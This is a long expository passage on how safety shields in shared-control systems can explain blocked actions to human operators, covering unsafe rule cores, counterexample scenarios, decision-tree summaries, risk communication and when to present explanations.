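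Assistance can also increase an operator's sense of control. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, tested a controller that deviates as little as possible from the operator's intent while keeping the system safe. In a simulation study with 66 participants, it improved perceived control, trust, task load and performance. The result probably differs from that of Collier and colleagues because their robot pulled towards its goal all the time, whereas this controller changes commands only as far as its constraints require. The tasks also differed, so comparing the two studies cannot confirm this explanation.

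Adjusting the assistance based on such measurements creates another risk, because the assistance also affects what the system measures. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) examines this risk in systems that regulate an operator's workload. Its example of harmful escalation is the Boeing 737 MAX, in which faulty sensor data led the automation to intervene repeatedly against the pilots. The proposed method derives its workload limits from a model of the operator working without assistance, so the assistance cannot shift the limits that constrain it. The filter always has a solution, because the automation can disengage. A braking filter cannot rely on disengaging, because the car hits the wall if the filter disengages when V reaches 0 and the driver does not brake.

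## Finding the rule and the scenario that make a choice unsafe

Unlike the arrows in the racing simulator, a preemptive shield can give a reason for its restrictions, because the game it is based on contains both the rules and the ways the environment could break them. In 2017, Bloem and colleagues proposed a method for extracting that reason and called a shield that uses the method an explanatory shield.

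When the shield blocks an action, the method has five steps:

1. Find an unsafe core, a set of rules that makes the action unsafe without help from the others and has no rule to spare.
2. Drop the signals that play no part in the conflict.
3. Compute a counterstrategy for the core, the environment's plan for forcing a violation.
4. Look for a countertrace, one fixed sequence of events that forces a violation whatever the operator does next.
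5. Draw a graph of every way the game can go against the countertrace or, if the search fails, against the counterstrategy.

The first two steps identify the rule responsible, and the other three show how the violation would come about.

### Six rules for a drone mission

Bloem and colleagues tried the method on a surveillance mission. The map has three tall buildings, a restricted zone, an area with poor radio contact, the path of a possible adversary and two ground sensors that report targets. The operator picks the drone's next waypoint under six rules:

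- P1: fly only to a directly connected waypoint.
- P2: leave the area with poor radio contact within one step.
- P3: leave the restricted zone within two steps.
- P4: visit locations on the adversary's path at most once in any three steps.
- P5: after a report from the first sensor, reach waypoint loc1 within seven steps (P5a), and after a report from the second, reach any of four other waypoints within seven steps (P5b).
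- P6: after a low-battery signal, reach the landing site within ten steps.

The shield was connected to AMASE, a flight simulator for drones. In the example, the drone is at loc11, inside the restricted zone, and has already spent two steps there.

| Next waypoint | Shield's decision | Rule responsible |
|---|---|---|
| loc3 or loc10 | Permitted | None |
| loc11 (staying put) or loc12 | Blocked | P3, because both are inside the zone |
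| Any other | Blocked | P1, because none is directly connected to loc11 |

Each blocked move here would break a rule immediately, so an operator who can see the map could probably work out the reason. The reason is harder to see when the move itself is legal. Suppose a restricted zone contains a waypoint X at its edge and a dead end Y, which connects only to X. The drone has just arrived at X, its first step inside the zone, and the operator wants to go on to Y. This move is legal because Y is next to X and P3 allows a second step inside. But the drone must be outside after the following move, and from Y it can only stay or go back to X, both of which are inside the zone.

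P1 and P3 make Y unsafe together but not separately, so they form the core. Under P1 alone, the drone could stay in the zone forever, and under P3 alone, it could jump from Y to any waypoint outside.

### Testing a set of rules

To define a core exactly, let C be a set of rules and W_C the winning region of the game that has only those rules. In state q, with the current sensor inputs e, the action a is unsafe under C if

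δ(q, e, a) ∉ W_C

where δ gives the next state. C is an unsafe core if a is unsafe under C but not under any smaller set contained in C. The definition printed in the 2017 article refers to the winning region of the whole specification where it should refer to W_C. Taken literally, it could not separate relevant rules from irrelevant ones, because the test would give the same result for every set. The accompanying text makes the intention clear, since it asks for rules that explain the unsafe action on their own.

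Removing a rule can never make a safe action unsafe, so a simple procedure can find a core with one test per rule. It leaves out each rule in turn and checks whether the action is still unsafe. If so, the rule stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. For the dead end, the procedure puts P1 and P3 back and discards the other four, assuming those four are irrelevant to the move.

An unsafe core is an unrealizable core of the game that starts in the state after the blocked move. In *Debugging Formal Specifications*, Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem had already developed ways to find unrealizable cores, to help engineers whose specifications contained mistakes. The explanatory shield uses their method to find unsafe cores.

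It also borrows their treatment of signals. An output signal is irrelevant if the conflict remains when the system can set that signal to any value. For example, if an operator controlled the drone's camera as well as its route, the explanation for Y would leave out the camera settings. In the drone study, the only output is a waypoint number encoded in four bits, and leaving out one of those bits would mean nothing to an operator. Engineers therefore have to define signals that people recognise before this step can simplify an explanation.

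### Several cores for one waypoint

A choice can have more than one core, even though no core has a rule to spare. At loc11, suppose another waypoint, Z, lies inside the zone but has no direct connection to the drone's position. P1 and P3 each block Z on their own, so Z has two cores of one rule each. The dead end Y, by contrast, has one core of two rules.

The difference matters if someone can lift a restriction:

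| Waypoint | Unsafe cores | If an authority opens the restricted zone |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end Y | One: P1 and P3 together | Y becomes available |
| Distant waypoint Z | Two: P1 alone, and P3 alone | Z stays blocked by P1 |

A display that read "blocked by P1 and P3" would be accurate in both cases, but the operator would not know from it what to ask for. If the display showed only one core for Z, the operator might get permission to stay in the zone and then find the waypoint still grey.

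To free an action, someone has to lift at least one rule from every core. A set of rules that does this is a hitting set, and it is minimal if every rule in it is needed. For Y, P1 alone is a minimal hitting set, and so is P3. The only minimal hitting set for Z contains both rules. Conversely, the cores are the minimal hitting sets of all these minimal repairs. Bloem and colleagues point to algorithms that use this relationship to compute unsafe cores efficiently.

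With six rules, an action can have at most 20 cores. The 2017 article gives no method for choosing which one to show. A core with fewer rules is quicker to read, but one that contains a rule the operator can get lifted may be more useful.

### The cost of finding cores

Bloem and colleagues found the cores in the drone study by computing a shield for every subset of the rules. The times below include computing all of these shields.

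| Rules | States with all listed rules | Time |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 16 | 0.01 s |
| P1 to P3 | 19 | 0.27 s |
| P1 to P4 | 23 | 0.92 s |
| P1, P5a | 84 | 0.90 s |
| P1, P2, P5a | 84 | 3.95 s |
| P1, P2, P3, P5a | 100 | 12.48 s |
| P1, P6 | 115 | 1.60 s |

These times are short enough for planning before a flight, but they are little guide to how long the full mission would take, because no run combines all six rules. P6 appears only with P1, and the two halves of P5 never appear together. Adding P2 to P1 and P5a more than quadrupled the time without adding any states, partly because the number of non-empty subsets rose from three to seven. Six rules have 63 non-empty subsets, and the three deadlines in P5 and P6 would also enlarge the tables.

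Computing a table for every subset of rules in advance lets the shield find a core by looking it up. Testing one rule at a time requires far less computation, but the operator has to wait while the software solves the games. With 20 rules, the software solves 20 games for each explanation instead of computing more than a million tables in advance.

For large specifications, Könighofer and colleagues recommend Delta Debugging, an algorithm that tries to discard whole groups of rules at once. On their test specifications, it was 157 times as fast overall as removing rules one by one. It was slower on one family of specifications, probably because the cores were large and most attempts to discard a group failed.

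### A scenario the operator can follow

The first four rules of the drone mission involve no input from the environment. The dead end is unsafe because of the map and the clock alone, so a counterstrategy adds no information. Scenarios are useful when the danger depends on events such as a sensor report or a change in the weather.

In the battery example, the shield blocks going out at distance 2 with 6 units, and the countertrace is wind on every move. If the operator goes out anyway and then heads straight home, the drone passes through these states:

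| Move | Distance from base | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| Before the blocked move | 2 | 6 |
| Out, in wind | 3 | 4 |
| Back, in wind | 2 | 2 |
| Back, in wind | 1 | 0 |

The battery runs out one move short of the base. An operator might ask whether another response would have saved the drone. After the windy move out, the operator has two more moves, each with three options, before the remaining 4 units are gone. A graph of these possibilities has only nine states. In the last five, the battery is flat and the drone is one to five moves from base, so none of the options would have saved it.

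A single countertrace is enough here because wind is always the environment's most damaging move. In other games, the environment has to react to what the operator does. Suppose the drone must fly home through one of two corridors, and another aircraft can enter either corridor, but not both, after the drone has committed to one. For any fixed flight path of the other aircraft, the operator could take the free corridor, so there is no countertrace. A counterstrategy exists, but it needs a separate case for each corridor, and a route with several such forks would need many more.

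Even when a countertrace exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. Könighofer and colleagues therefore use a heuristic that builds the trace one input at a time. It keeps a list of all the states the game could be in, given the inputs so far and any choices the system might have made. It then looks for an input that the counterstrategy allows in every state on the list, adds it to the trace and updates the list. If no such input exists, the heuristic stops without finding a countertrace. It may miss one because it chose a poor input earlier, or because the counterstrategy it started from does not contain every way of forcing a violation.

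The heuristic found a countertrace for 60% of 30 deliberately faulty hardware specifications when it started from the whole specification, and for 80% when it started from a core. Computing a core first also made the specifications 90% smaller on average. In four cases, the graph of possible plays shrank from more than 1,000 states to between 36 and 58. In three others it grew, once from 7 states to 63, because the system has more legal moves when there are fewer rules.

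These specifications describe data buses and buffers, and the researchers' intended readers were engineers with time to study a graph. For the drone mission, Bloem and colleagues report computing cores but give no results for countertraces. They did not test the explanations with operators.

### Worst cases that look far-fetched

A countertrace shows that the rules could be broken, even if that is unlikely. If each move independently has a one in ten chance of wind, the scenario in the battery example happens on average once in a thousand attempts. An operator who has flown the route for months in calm weather may find "wind on every move" a poor reason for a grey waypoint.

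Some implausible scenarios would be errors in the explanation itself. Könighofer and colleagues keep every assumption about the environment when they reduce a specification to a core, because otherwise the counterstrategy could use behaviour that the engineers had ruled out. In the corridor example, dropping the assumption that the aircraft can enter only one corridor would produce a simple countertrace in which the aircraft blocks both. The operator would then read about an event that the shield's model excludes.

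If the scenario does follow from the model but is implausible, it can show the operator which assumption to question. For example, an operator in a sheltered valley who reads "wind on every move" can report that assumption to the engineers, but would not learn of it from a grey waypoint alone.

### Putting the reason into words

A core is a set of formulas, and a countertrace is a sequence of signal values. A display would need to explain the dead end with a sentence such as "From Y you can only stay or return to X, and both are inside the zone you must leave." Printing P1 and P3 in English would not be enough, because the operator would still have to work out how they combine to create the dead end.

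*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) addresses a related problem with a system that takes instructions for a robot in ordinary English and tries to synthesize a controller. If it fails, it briefly explains the cause to the user. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) describes an extended version, which records how each sentence became a set of formulas. After finding a core, the software uses this record to trace the core back to the user's own words.

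In one example, a user gives a hospital robot four instructions: never use the camera in a restricted area, avoid the lounge, start in the central hall and always keep the camera on. The robot breaks a rule as soon as it starts. Nine of the twelve rooms are restricted, so the first instruction produces nine bans. The explanation includes all four instructions but only three of the bans, those for the halls. It includes the instruction to avoid the lounge because the lounge is not restricted, and without that instruction the robot could have gone there immediately with its camera on.

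This approach works well for people who wrote the rules. A drone operator may never have read P1 to P6, so quoting them would be less helpful.

When the conflict depends on what the environment does, Lignos and colleagues use a game as well as sentences. The user plays the robot against an adversarial environment, an idea Raman and Kress-Gazit introduced in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors*. Suppose the instructions are to follow the user and stay out of the kitchen. The game puts the person being followed in the kitchen. When the player tries to send the robot after them, the software blocks the move and displays the instruction about the kitchen. This resembles an explanatory shield, but the software checks only a single step. It would allow flying into the dead end, because the violation comes only on the next move.

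Lignos and colleagues tested the language system with 14 people, who directed a simulated robot through a building to find and defuse bombs. All of them completed the task, and the software correctly interpreted 94.1% of the 559 commands in the analysis. Its replies to failed commands seem to have helped people rephrase them. But the study did not measure whether people understood why a task was impossible.

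Explanations are harder to shorten when a rule limits a probability. One path to an accident may be too unlikely to exceed the limit by itself, so the evidence has to be a collection of paths. *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) describes such a collection using sentences of the form "The robot [does something] when [it is somewhere]". Its algorithm chooses the paths and the sentences together to use as few sentences as possible.

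In one example, a warehouse robot's probability of entering an area reserved for people must be at most 0.3. The counterexample contains six states, which would take six sentences to describe one at a time. The algorithm describes them in four, because "The robot moves south when north of pick-up area" covers three of the states. On larger maps of 100 to 2,500 cells, three sentences were always enough, and the computation took 1.4 to 32 seconds. An older method, which finds the counterexample with the fewest states, reached the one-hour time limit on the three largest maps.

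The short descriptions lose some accuracy. A reader would naturally take a sentence as a general rule, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold everywhere it seems to apply. For example, the robot might move east in some other cell north of the pick-up area. A counterexample described in fewer sentences can also contain more states. On the 400-cell map, the three sentences covered 39 states, while the older method found a counterexample with 19. Feng and colleagues counted sentences but did not test them on readers, so we don't know which of the two a person would understand more easily.

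## Explaining restrictions that rest on risk estimates or large tables

Naming the rules behind a blocked choice helps most when there are several rules. If a robot crossing a frozen lake has only one safety rule, never to fall into a hole, then every blocked move has the same unsafe core, which the operator already knows. The operator wants to know why a particular move from a particular tile is too risky.

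The shield's table does not show why an action is forbidden. Each entry pairs one situation with the actions permitted in it. The algorithm worked out the consequences of each action to produce that entry, but did not store them. In Rieder and colleagues' largest highway example, a driver would have to find their situation among 232,216 entries, and would then see only gaps, lanes and speeds, paired with permitted actions such as "brake or switch left". Merging similar entries, as in the bouncing-ball shield, does not add reasons either. Brorholt and colleagues list an explanation of why a state is unsafe among possible improvements.

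A decision tree is a more readable form of the same table, made of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the gap at least 20 metres?", that lead to a leaf with the answer. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, argue that each question should be small enough for a person's working memory and should relate to the system's real state. However, one tree for a whole shield can have hundreds of nodes, counting both questions and answers. A shield permits every safe action, so each leaf holds a set of actions. With five actions on the highway (accelerate, brake, carry on and two lane changes), there are 31 possible sets, and the tree must separate two situations even if their sets differ by only one action.

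### Three trees for one blocked action

Rieder and colleagues replace the single tree with three smaller ones:

1. The first tree sorts all situations into four groups. In a safe state, every action is within the risk threshold. In a critical state, only some are, and in a dangerous state, none. In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened. Engineers compute this tree before operation.
2. The second tree covers only the situations that share a leaf of the first tree with the current one. Its leaves list the permitted actions or, in a dangerous state, the safest action. The software computes this tree during operation.
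3. The third tree, called an execution tree, covers one blocked action. It shows likely sequences of events that start with that action and end in a violation, even though the system takes the safest available action at every later step.

In the introductory example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an object is at position 7, so the gap is 4 metres. The operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed.

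| Tree | Explanation |
|---|---|
| First | The state is critical because the gap is between 3 and 10 metres. |
| Second | Only braking is safe because the gap is less than 5 metres. With a larger gap, keeping the speed would also be safe. |
| Third | At the same speed, the vehicle reaches position 5. Even if it then brakes, it hits the object within two more steps. |

The first two trees show the limits but don't justify them. A driver who wonders why the limit is 5 metres and not 4 needs the third tree. The second tree is still useful because it shows what would have to change for the choice to become available.

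To build an execution tree, the algorithm adds unsafe sequences, the most probable first, until their total probability reaches the threshold. In the battery example, going out from distance 2 with 6 units has a risk of 0.0037, so a threshold of 0.002 would block it. The tree would then contain three of the four ways to fail:

| Moves with wind | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First, second and third | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
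| First, second and fourth | 0.0009 | 0.0019 |
| First, third and fourth | 0.0009 | 0.0028 |
| Second, third and fourth | 0.0009 | Left out |

The total of 0.0028 is enough to justify the block, but it understates the risk. The last three sequences are equally likely, so the algorithm leaves one out arbitrarily. Here, the wind blows on the first move in every sequence shown, so an operator might wrongly conclude that a calm first move makes the flight safe.

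### How much smaller the trees are

In the frozen-lake test, a robot moves in four directions on a grid and has a 5% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. The shield blocks a move if the chance of ever falling into a hole exceeds 0.075. In the published example, it blocks a move north because the sequences in the execution tree have a total probability of 0.08. The actual risk may be higher, since the algorithm stops adding sequences once it has enough.

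Rieder and colleagues generated random lakes from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 tiles, ten of each size. The trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the tables. When holes covered about 4% of the tiles, the trees stayed small even on the largest lakes. At 20% they grew, because a tile with several holes around it may be dangerous instead of critical, and the two are harder to tell apart. Each tree took about two seconds to compute, which is acceptable for an operator planning a route but too slow for a driver about to brake.

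The other tests used a threshold of 0. On the highway, the car had to keep 20 metres from other vehicles. In the taxiing tests, an aircraft had to stay close to the centre line.

| Scenario | Table entries | Nodes in single tree | Nodes in first tree | Nodes in second tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
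| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

With three lanes and variable speed, the first two trees together have about 102 nodes, less than a fifth of the single tree's 555. The appendix gives different sizes for this case, just under 70 nodes for the first tree and an average of 36 for the second, but the total is similar. Splitting the tree saves little or nothing in simpler cases. On slippery ground, for example, the two trees together have 38 nodes, one more than the single tree. Some second trees are also much larger than the average. With two lanes and variable speed, one has 81 nodes while the others are small.

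Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes and left a user study for later. But someone who asks about one situation follows only one path through a tree. *Literati* (2026), which presents a method for learning decision trees, describes interpretability as particularly sensitive to path depth and the number of leaves. If the 555-node tree were perfectly balanced, no path would have more than nine questions. Balanced trees with 57 and 45 nodes would need up to five questions each, or ten in total. Real trees are rarely balanced, so these figures are only a rough guide, but trees with far fewer nodes do not necessarily give shorter explanations. The smaller trees probably help most when an operator wants to study the restrictions before a mission, or needs only the first tree.

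### Features that make trees small

Small trees depend on good features, the quantities that a tree's questions refer to. For the frozen lake, Rieder and colleagues supplied the robot's coordinates and its distance from the nearest hole, both overall and in each direction. For the highway, one of their features is the room that a car would have to spare after accelerating:

room = d − (v + Δv − v′) − 20

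Here d is the gap to the car in front, v and v′ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, Δv is the gain in speed, and 20 metres is the required gap. Suppose a car at 25 m/s is 30 metres behind one at 20 m/s and could gain 2 m/s. In a one-second step, the gap would shrink by 7 metres to 23 metres, which is 3 metres more than required.

A feature like this shortens the tree because it already contains part of the prediction. In the worst-case battery example, an engineer could define the reserve as b − 2d, the energy left after a flight home in constant wind. Away from base, the whole shield would then fit in a tree with three leaves:

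- Reserve of 4 or more: return, hover or go out.
- Reserve of 2 or 3: return or hover.
- Reserve of 0 or 1: return.

Without this feature, a tree that asks first about the distance and then about the battery needs 12 leaves for a 10-unit battery.

The shorter tree is easier only for someone who understands the reserve. Brorholt and colleagues' energy-based shield for the bouncing ball has only 79 regions, but a player sees the ball's height, not its energy. On one dataset in *Literati*, a tree with more complex questions needed 20 leaves to match the training accuracy of a 40-leaf tree with simple ones. Counting leaves does not measure the extra effort that each complex question takes.

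For the three-lane highway, Rieder and colleagues report that another feature would drastically shrink the first tree, but defining it would require more detailed knowledge of the problem. They plan to automate the search for features. An automatic search would also need a way to reject features that operators cannot interpret.

### Conveying small probabilities

An operator also has to understand the risk itself. Most evidence on how people understand small probabilities comes from medicine, where patients read about side effects and other harms.

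People tend to overestimate a risk that is described only in words. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers*, reviewed ten randomised trials and found that readers perceived probabilities as higher when they were expressed in words than in numbers. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, an experiment that compared words alone with words and numbers together, found that this effect was strongest for low probabilities. An operator who reads that going out carries "a small risk" might therefore imagine far more than 37 failures in 10,000 flights, and think the restriction is better justified than it is.

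*Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024) recommends statements of the form "X in 100", even for low values. This works for the frozen lake, where at least 8 in 100 moves north from that tile would end in a hole. It works less well for the drone, whose risk is 0.37 in 100. Both figures assume that every later move is the safest one available, so an explanation needs to include that condition.

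Another option is an icon array, a picture of 100 figures with the affected ones highlighted. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, icon arrays reduce denominator neglect, the tendency to notice the bad outcomes and overlook the total number of cases. An execution tree may encourage this mistake because it contains only the bad outcomes. However, *Narrative visualizations* points out that icon arrays present a final estimate without showing how it was reached. Showing an execution tree next to an icon array would address both weaknesses.

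It is less clear whether a better format would lead to better decisions. Ancker, Benda and colleagues, in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, conclude that the evidence that numbers can influence perceptions is far stronger than the evidence that they can change behaviour. No format can justify the threshold either. The frozen-lake shield permits a risk of 7.5 in 100 and blocks one of 8 in 100 because an engineer set the threshold between them.

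### Simpler reasons that no longer match the shield

The first two trees match the shield exactly because the learning algorithm keeps running until they classify every state correctly. Chakraborty and colleagues shrink trees without losing this accuracy by converting them into diagrams in which identical parts appear only once. In half of their test cases, the diagrams were no larger than the trees.

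Other methods save more space by leaving something out. Chakraborty and colleagues mention safe early stopping, which keeps only one of the permitted actions in each state. The resulting controller is still safe, but it would mislead an operator as an explanation, because the tree might list only braking where changing lanes is also safe. *dtControl 2.0* (2021), which describes the tool Rieder and colleagues used to build their trees, warns that this reduction can also break a guarantee of reaching a goal. For example, the smaller tree might keep only waiting where a drone may either wait or fly on.

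Cano Córdoba suggests simplifying the shield itself, though this may cause some unnecessary interference. For the drone with a 10-unit battery, an engineer could replace the limits on going out with a single rule that the drone may go further out only with at least 8 units. This rule is safe on any flight from base, and operators could remember it without a tree. The explanation would be accurate, but the rule would block a safe option that the original shield permits, which is going further out at distance 1 with 7 units.

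Rieder et al. and Cano Córdoba also suggest using generative AI to explain a shield's reasons in ordinary language, but a fluent explanation may not match what the shield computed. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested whether three open-weight language models could answer the questions that such explanations depend on. They described seven MDPs to the models, including a slippery lake and a reservoir, and asked, for example, which action was best or which of two states was safer. They compared the replies with exact answers from a model checker.

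The best model, Qwen3.5, passed 85% of the tests. Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, below the 51% for random answers. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on a river-crossing puzzle but only 59% on a scheduling task, where random answers scored 53%. On the reservoir task, it identified the safer of two states in 55% of randomly selected cases and in 45% of cases that Gross and Spieker selected because the risks were close. Close comparisons also matter for shields, such as the one between the risk of 0.08 and the threshold of 0.075.

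These error rates are probably too pessimistic for a shield, because the models had to work out the answers from a description, whereas a model that rewords an execution tree would already have them. However, the tests used short answers in a fixed format, and a full paragraph leaves more room for error. The grading method may be more relevant to shields than the scores, because software could check each claim about an action against the shield's own risk figures before the operator reads it.

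Asking people whether an explanation sounds right would not adequately check its faithfulness. In tests of three language models on a text-classification task, *ICE* (2026) found no correlation between how well explanations matched human judgement and how faithfully they reflected the model's computation.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation is only as accurate as the shield's model. On the three-lane highway with variable speed, Rieder and colleagues saw a few crashes despite the shield, because their traffic model was not fully accurate. An execution tree computed from that model could not have predicted these crashes.

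### When the reason is a rule

Some systems derive their restrictions from explicit norms, which state what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The reason for a restriction is then the norm and the fact that made it apply. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, gives the example of a robot delivering a package across a narrow bridge. The robot must not push anyone off the bridge, and it must rescue anyone who has fallen into the water. A priority order determines what it does when it cannot do both. If a person were operating this robot, the display could simply show the message "The way ahead is blocked because someone is on the bridge."

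*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes software that combines norms with the facts of the situation and uses a theorem prover to determine which obligations follow. Many norms have exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls a norm activated when its condition follows from the known facts, and defeated when another norm creates an exception to it. For example, an exception for medical flights could defeat a ban on entering a restricted zone. An explanation could include both the ban and the unmet condition for the exception, which a risk figure cannot provide.

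People can also dispute a norm in its own terms. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture for AI agents, GRACE, in which an adviser can respond that an action was wrong for a particular reason and name what the agent should have done instead. The system then revises its set of reasons, so it doesn't have to cover every relevant case from the start, as a fixed rule set does. The paper illustrates the idea with an AI therapist and leaves empirical evaluation for later.

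However, a system that checks norms only against the next move can miss dangers further ahead, such as the dead end in the drone mission. Matching actions to norms is also not straightforward when outcomes are uncertain, as Jahn and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if a norm forbids endangering people and a flight over a crowd has a one in a thousand chance of engine failure, someone has to decide whether that flight breaks the norm.

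Dargasz proposes enforcing the ban on pushing people off the bridge with techniques such as shielding. The shield might stop the robot while it is still several steps from anyone, because moving on risks a collision. "Someone is on the bridge" would still be the right norm-based reason, but an operator who saw plenty of space would also need to know the sequence of events that could lead to the collision.

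## Deciding when and how to present the reason

An accurate reason is useless to an operator who has no time to take it in. Once the software has found the rule, scenario or risk figure behind a blocked choice, designers still have to decide how much of it to show, when and in what form. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) similarly argues that surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one, are not explanations until someone tailors their content to the people who need it.

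### Rule, consequence or alternative

In the worst-case battery example, the shield blocks flying further out when the drone is two moves from base with 6 units left. A message about this could contain:

- the rule: the battery must not run out away from base
- the consequence: in steady wind, the drone would run out of power one move short of base
- the nearest permitted alternatives: hover for one move, or return

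Naming the rule takes few words, and it is enough if the operator can see how the choice would break it, as with a waypoint inside a restricted zone. In this example, 6 units may sound like plenty for a waypoint three moves from base, so the operator also needs to be told the consequence. An operator in a hurry may find the alternatives most useful, even though they do not justify the restriction, because the operator still has to choose something.

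In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) asked non-experts to rate a robot's explanations. Participants rated explanations based on the probability of reaching the goal higher than technical ones based on the robot's internal value estimates. They also preferred counterfactual explanations, which compare the robot's action with one it did not take, to explanations of a single action.

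Garlan's *Model Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (2021) shows how software can word such a comparison by filling a template with a planner's figures. In his example, a robot chooses corridor A, which takes two minutes with a 5% risk of collision, over corridor B, which takes one minute with a 20% risk. The message gives all four figures and adds that the time saved is not worth the extra risk.

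A probabilistic shield has similar figures, but it only compares the risk with a threshold. Its message should therefore give the threshold and not imply that the software weighed time against risk.

### Short texts and long ones

In *Wait, But Why?*, Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues (2021) tested how much text people can use while events continue. They showed 111 players of the video game Dota 2 a ten-minute broadcast of a professional match. One group saw only the broadcast. The other two groups also had a map with 12 clickable markers, which opened short texts about what had happened for one group and longer texts about why for the other.

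| Group | Average words per text | Correct answers out of 7 | Mental effort (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No texts | – | 3.78 | 5.10 |
| What happened | 22 | 5.03 | 5.65 |
| Why it happened | 75 | 4.64 | 6.20 |

Viewers who saw short texts remembered significantly more than viewers who saw none, but viewers who saw long texts did not. Only the long texts required significantly more effort than the broadcast alone.

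This is better evidence for brevity than for leaving out reasons. The "why" texts were more than three times as long, so their length, their content or both could explain the result. All seven questions were also about what had happened, so the group given reasons had no chance to show that it understood the match better.

### Before, during or after the choice

A preemptive shield computes its list of allowed choices before the operator decides, so the display can show the reasons for the restrictions while the operator can still plan around them. But showing every reason would give the operator too much to read. At loc11 in the 2017 drone mission, for example, only two waypoints are available, so the display would have to explain why each of the others is not. A better design might show a reason only when the operator points at an unavailable waypoint, which is shown in grey.

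If the software waits to explain a restriction until the operator tries a blocked choice, it can show the reason for that particular choice. But the explanation then interrupts the operator when they may be short of time.

With a corrective shield, a written reason usually has to come after the correction. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 2.5 seconds. Robertson and colleagues cite an average reading speed of 238 words per minute, at which a driver could read about ten words in that time, and only by looking away from the road. The arrows in the racing simulator were quicker to read but gave no reason.

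*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* distinguishes real-time, post-action and forensic explanations. Post-action explanations come slightly late but are still useful. The driver might see one once the car has stopped, for example. It would be too late to improve that decision, but it may keep the driver from mistaking the braking for a fault.

Operators do not need a reason every time a choice is restricted. According to *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (2021), the need for an explanation grows with the complexity of the situation and the cost of the action, and shrinks as the situation becomes familiar. An operator who meets the same grey waypoint for the twentieth time probably needs no message, unless the reason has changed, for example from wind to closed airspace. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling*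 (2026) treats explaining as a decision process in which the best strategy changes with the system's model of the listener.

### Explaining as an action with a cost

*Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) includes explanations in the system's plan. An explanation can help the operator act effectively, but it also has drawbacks, such as delay. A planner uses a probabilistic model to determine when an explanation would improve the system's overall utility. The paper's example is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with requests.

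In an MDP, "explain" can be one more action available to the automation. It leads to a state in which the operator is more likely to respond correctly but has less time left. The algorithm that plans the other actions can then also plan when to explain.

A toy case with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose operators respond correctly 70% of the time without a reason and 90% of the time with one, but reading makes them miss the deadline with probability m. If a missed deadline counts as a failure, explaining pays only if

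0.9 × (1 − m) > 0.7

so m must be below about 22%. If each explanation also uses up attention worth 5 percentage points of correct responses, the limit falls to about 17%. For experienced operators who already respond correctly 85% of the time, it is below 6% even without that extra cost. The calculation therefore agrees with the advice to explain familiar situations less often.

The length of the message affects m. Suppose the operator's spare time is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 seconds. A 22-word text takes about 5.5 seconds to read, so it causes a missed deadline in 9% of cases and raises the success rate from 70% to 82%. A 75-word text takes about 19 seconds and causes a missed deadline in 32% of cases, so it would lower the success rate even if everyone who finished reading responded correctly.

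Explaining at a quieter moment avoids much of this burden. In *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of planning to choose the timing and form of notifications that prepare a person for a coming task. For a drone crew, that could mean explaining the battery limit before take-off on a windy day.

### A shield that triggers explanations

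A shield can also determine when to explain, because it detects every conflict between what someone chose and what the system will do. Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2025), in *What is behind the curtain?*, applied this idea to a robot that learns to cross a grid while a person watches. Their 2023 preprint, *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, describes the method.

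The shield first replaces any unsafe action with a random safe one. It then switches to the action the person prefers if that action is safe and the robot's estimate of its value is at least as high. If the final action differs from the robot's original choice, the robot explains the change by comparing the two.

The preprint also calls for an explanation when the robot cannot follow the person's preference, but the printed algorithm gives none if the robot keeps its original choice. Someone who asked for a northern route could therefore watch the robot turn south without learning why.

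In the experiment, 26 people placed obstacles and a goal on the grid and chose one of four preferences, such as passing obstacles clockwise. Each person then saw four versions of the robot: one followed the preference, one explained its actions, one did both and one did neither. Participants rated how well they understood the robot's moves, how well they could predict them and how closely the moves matched their expectations. The researchers combined these ratings into a transparency score.

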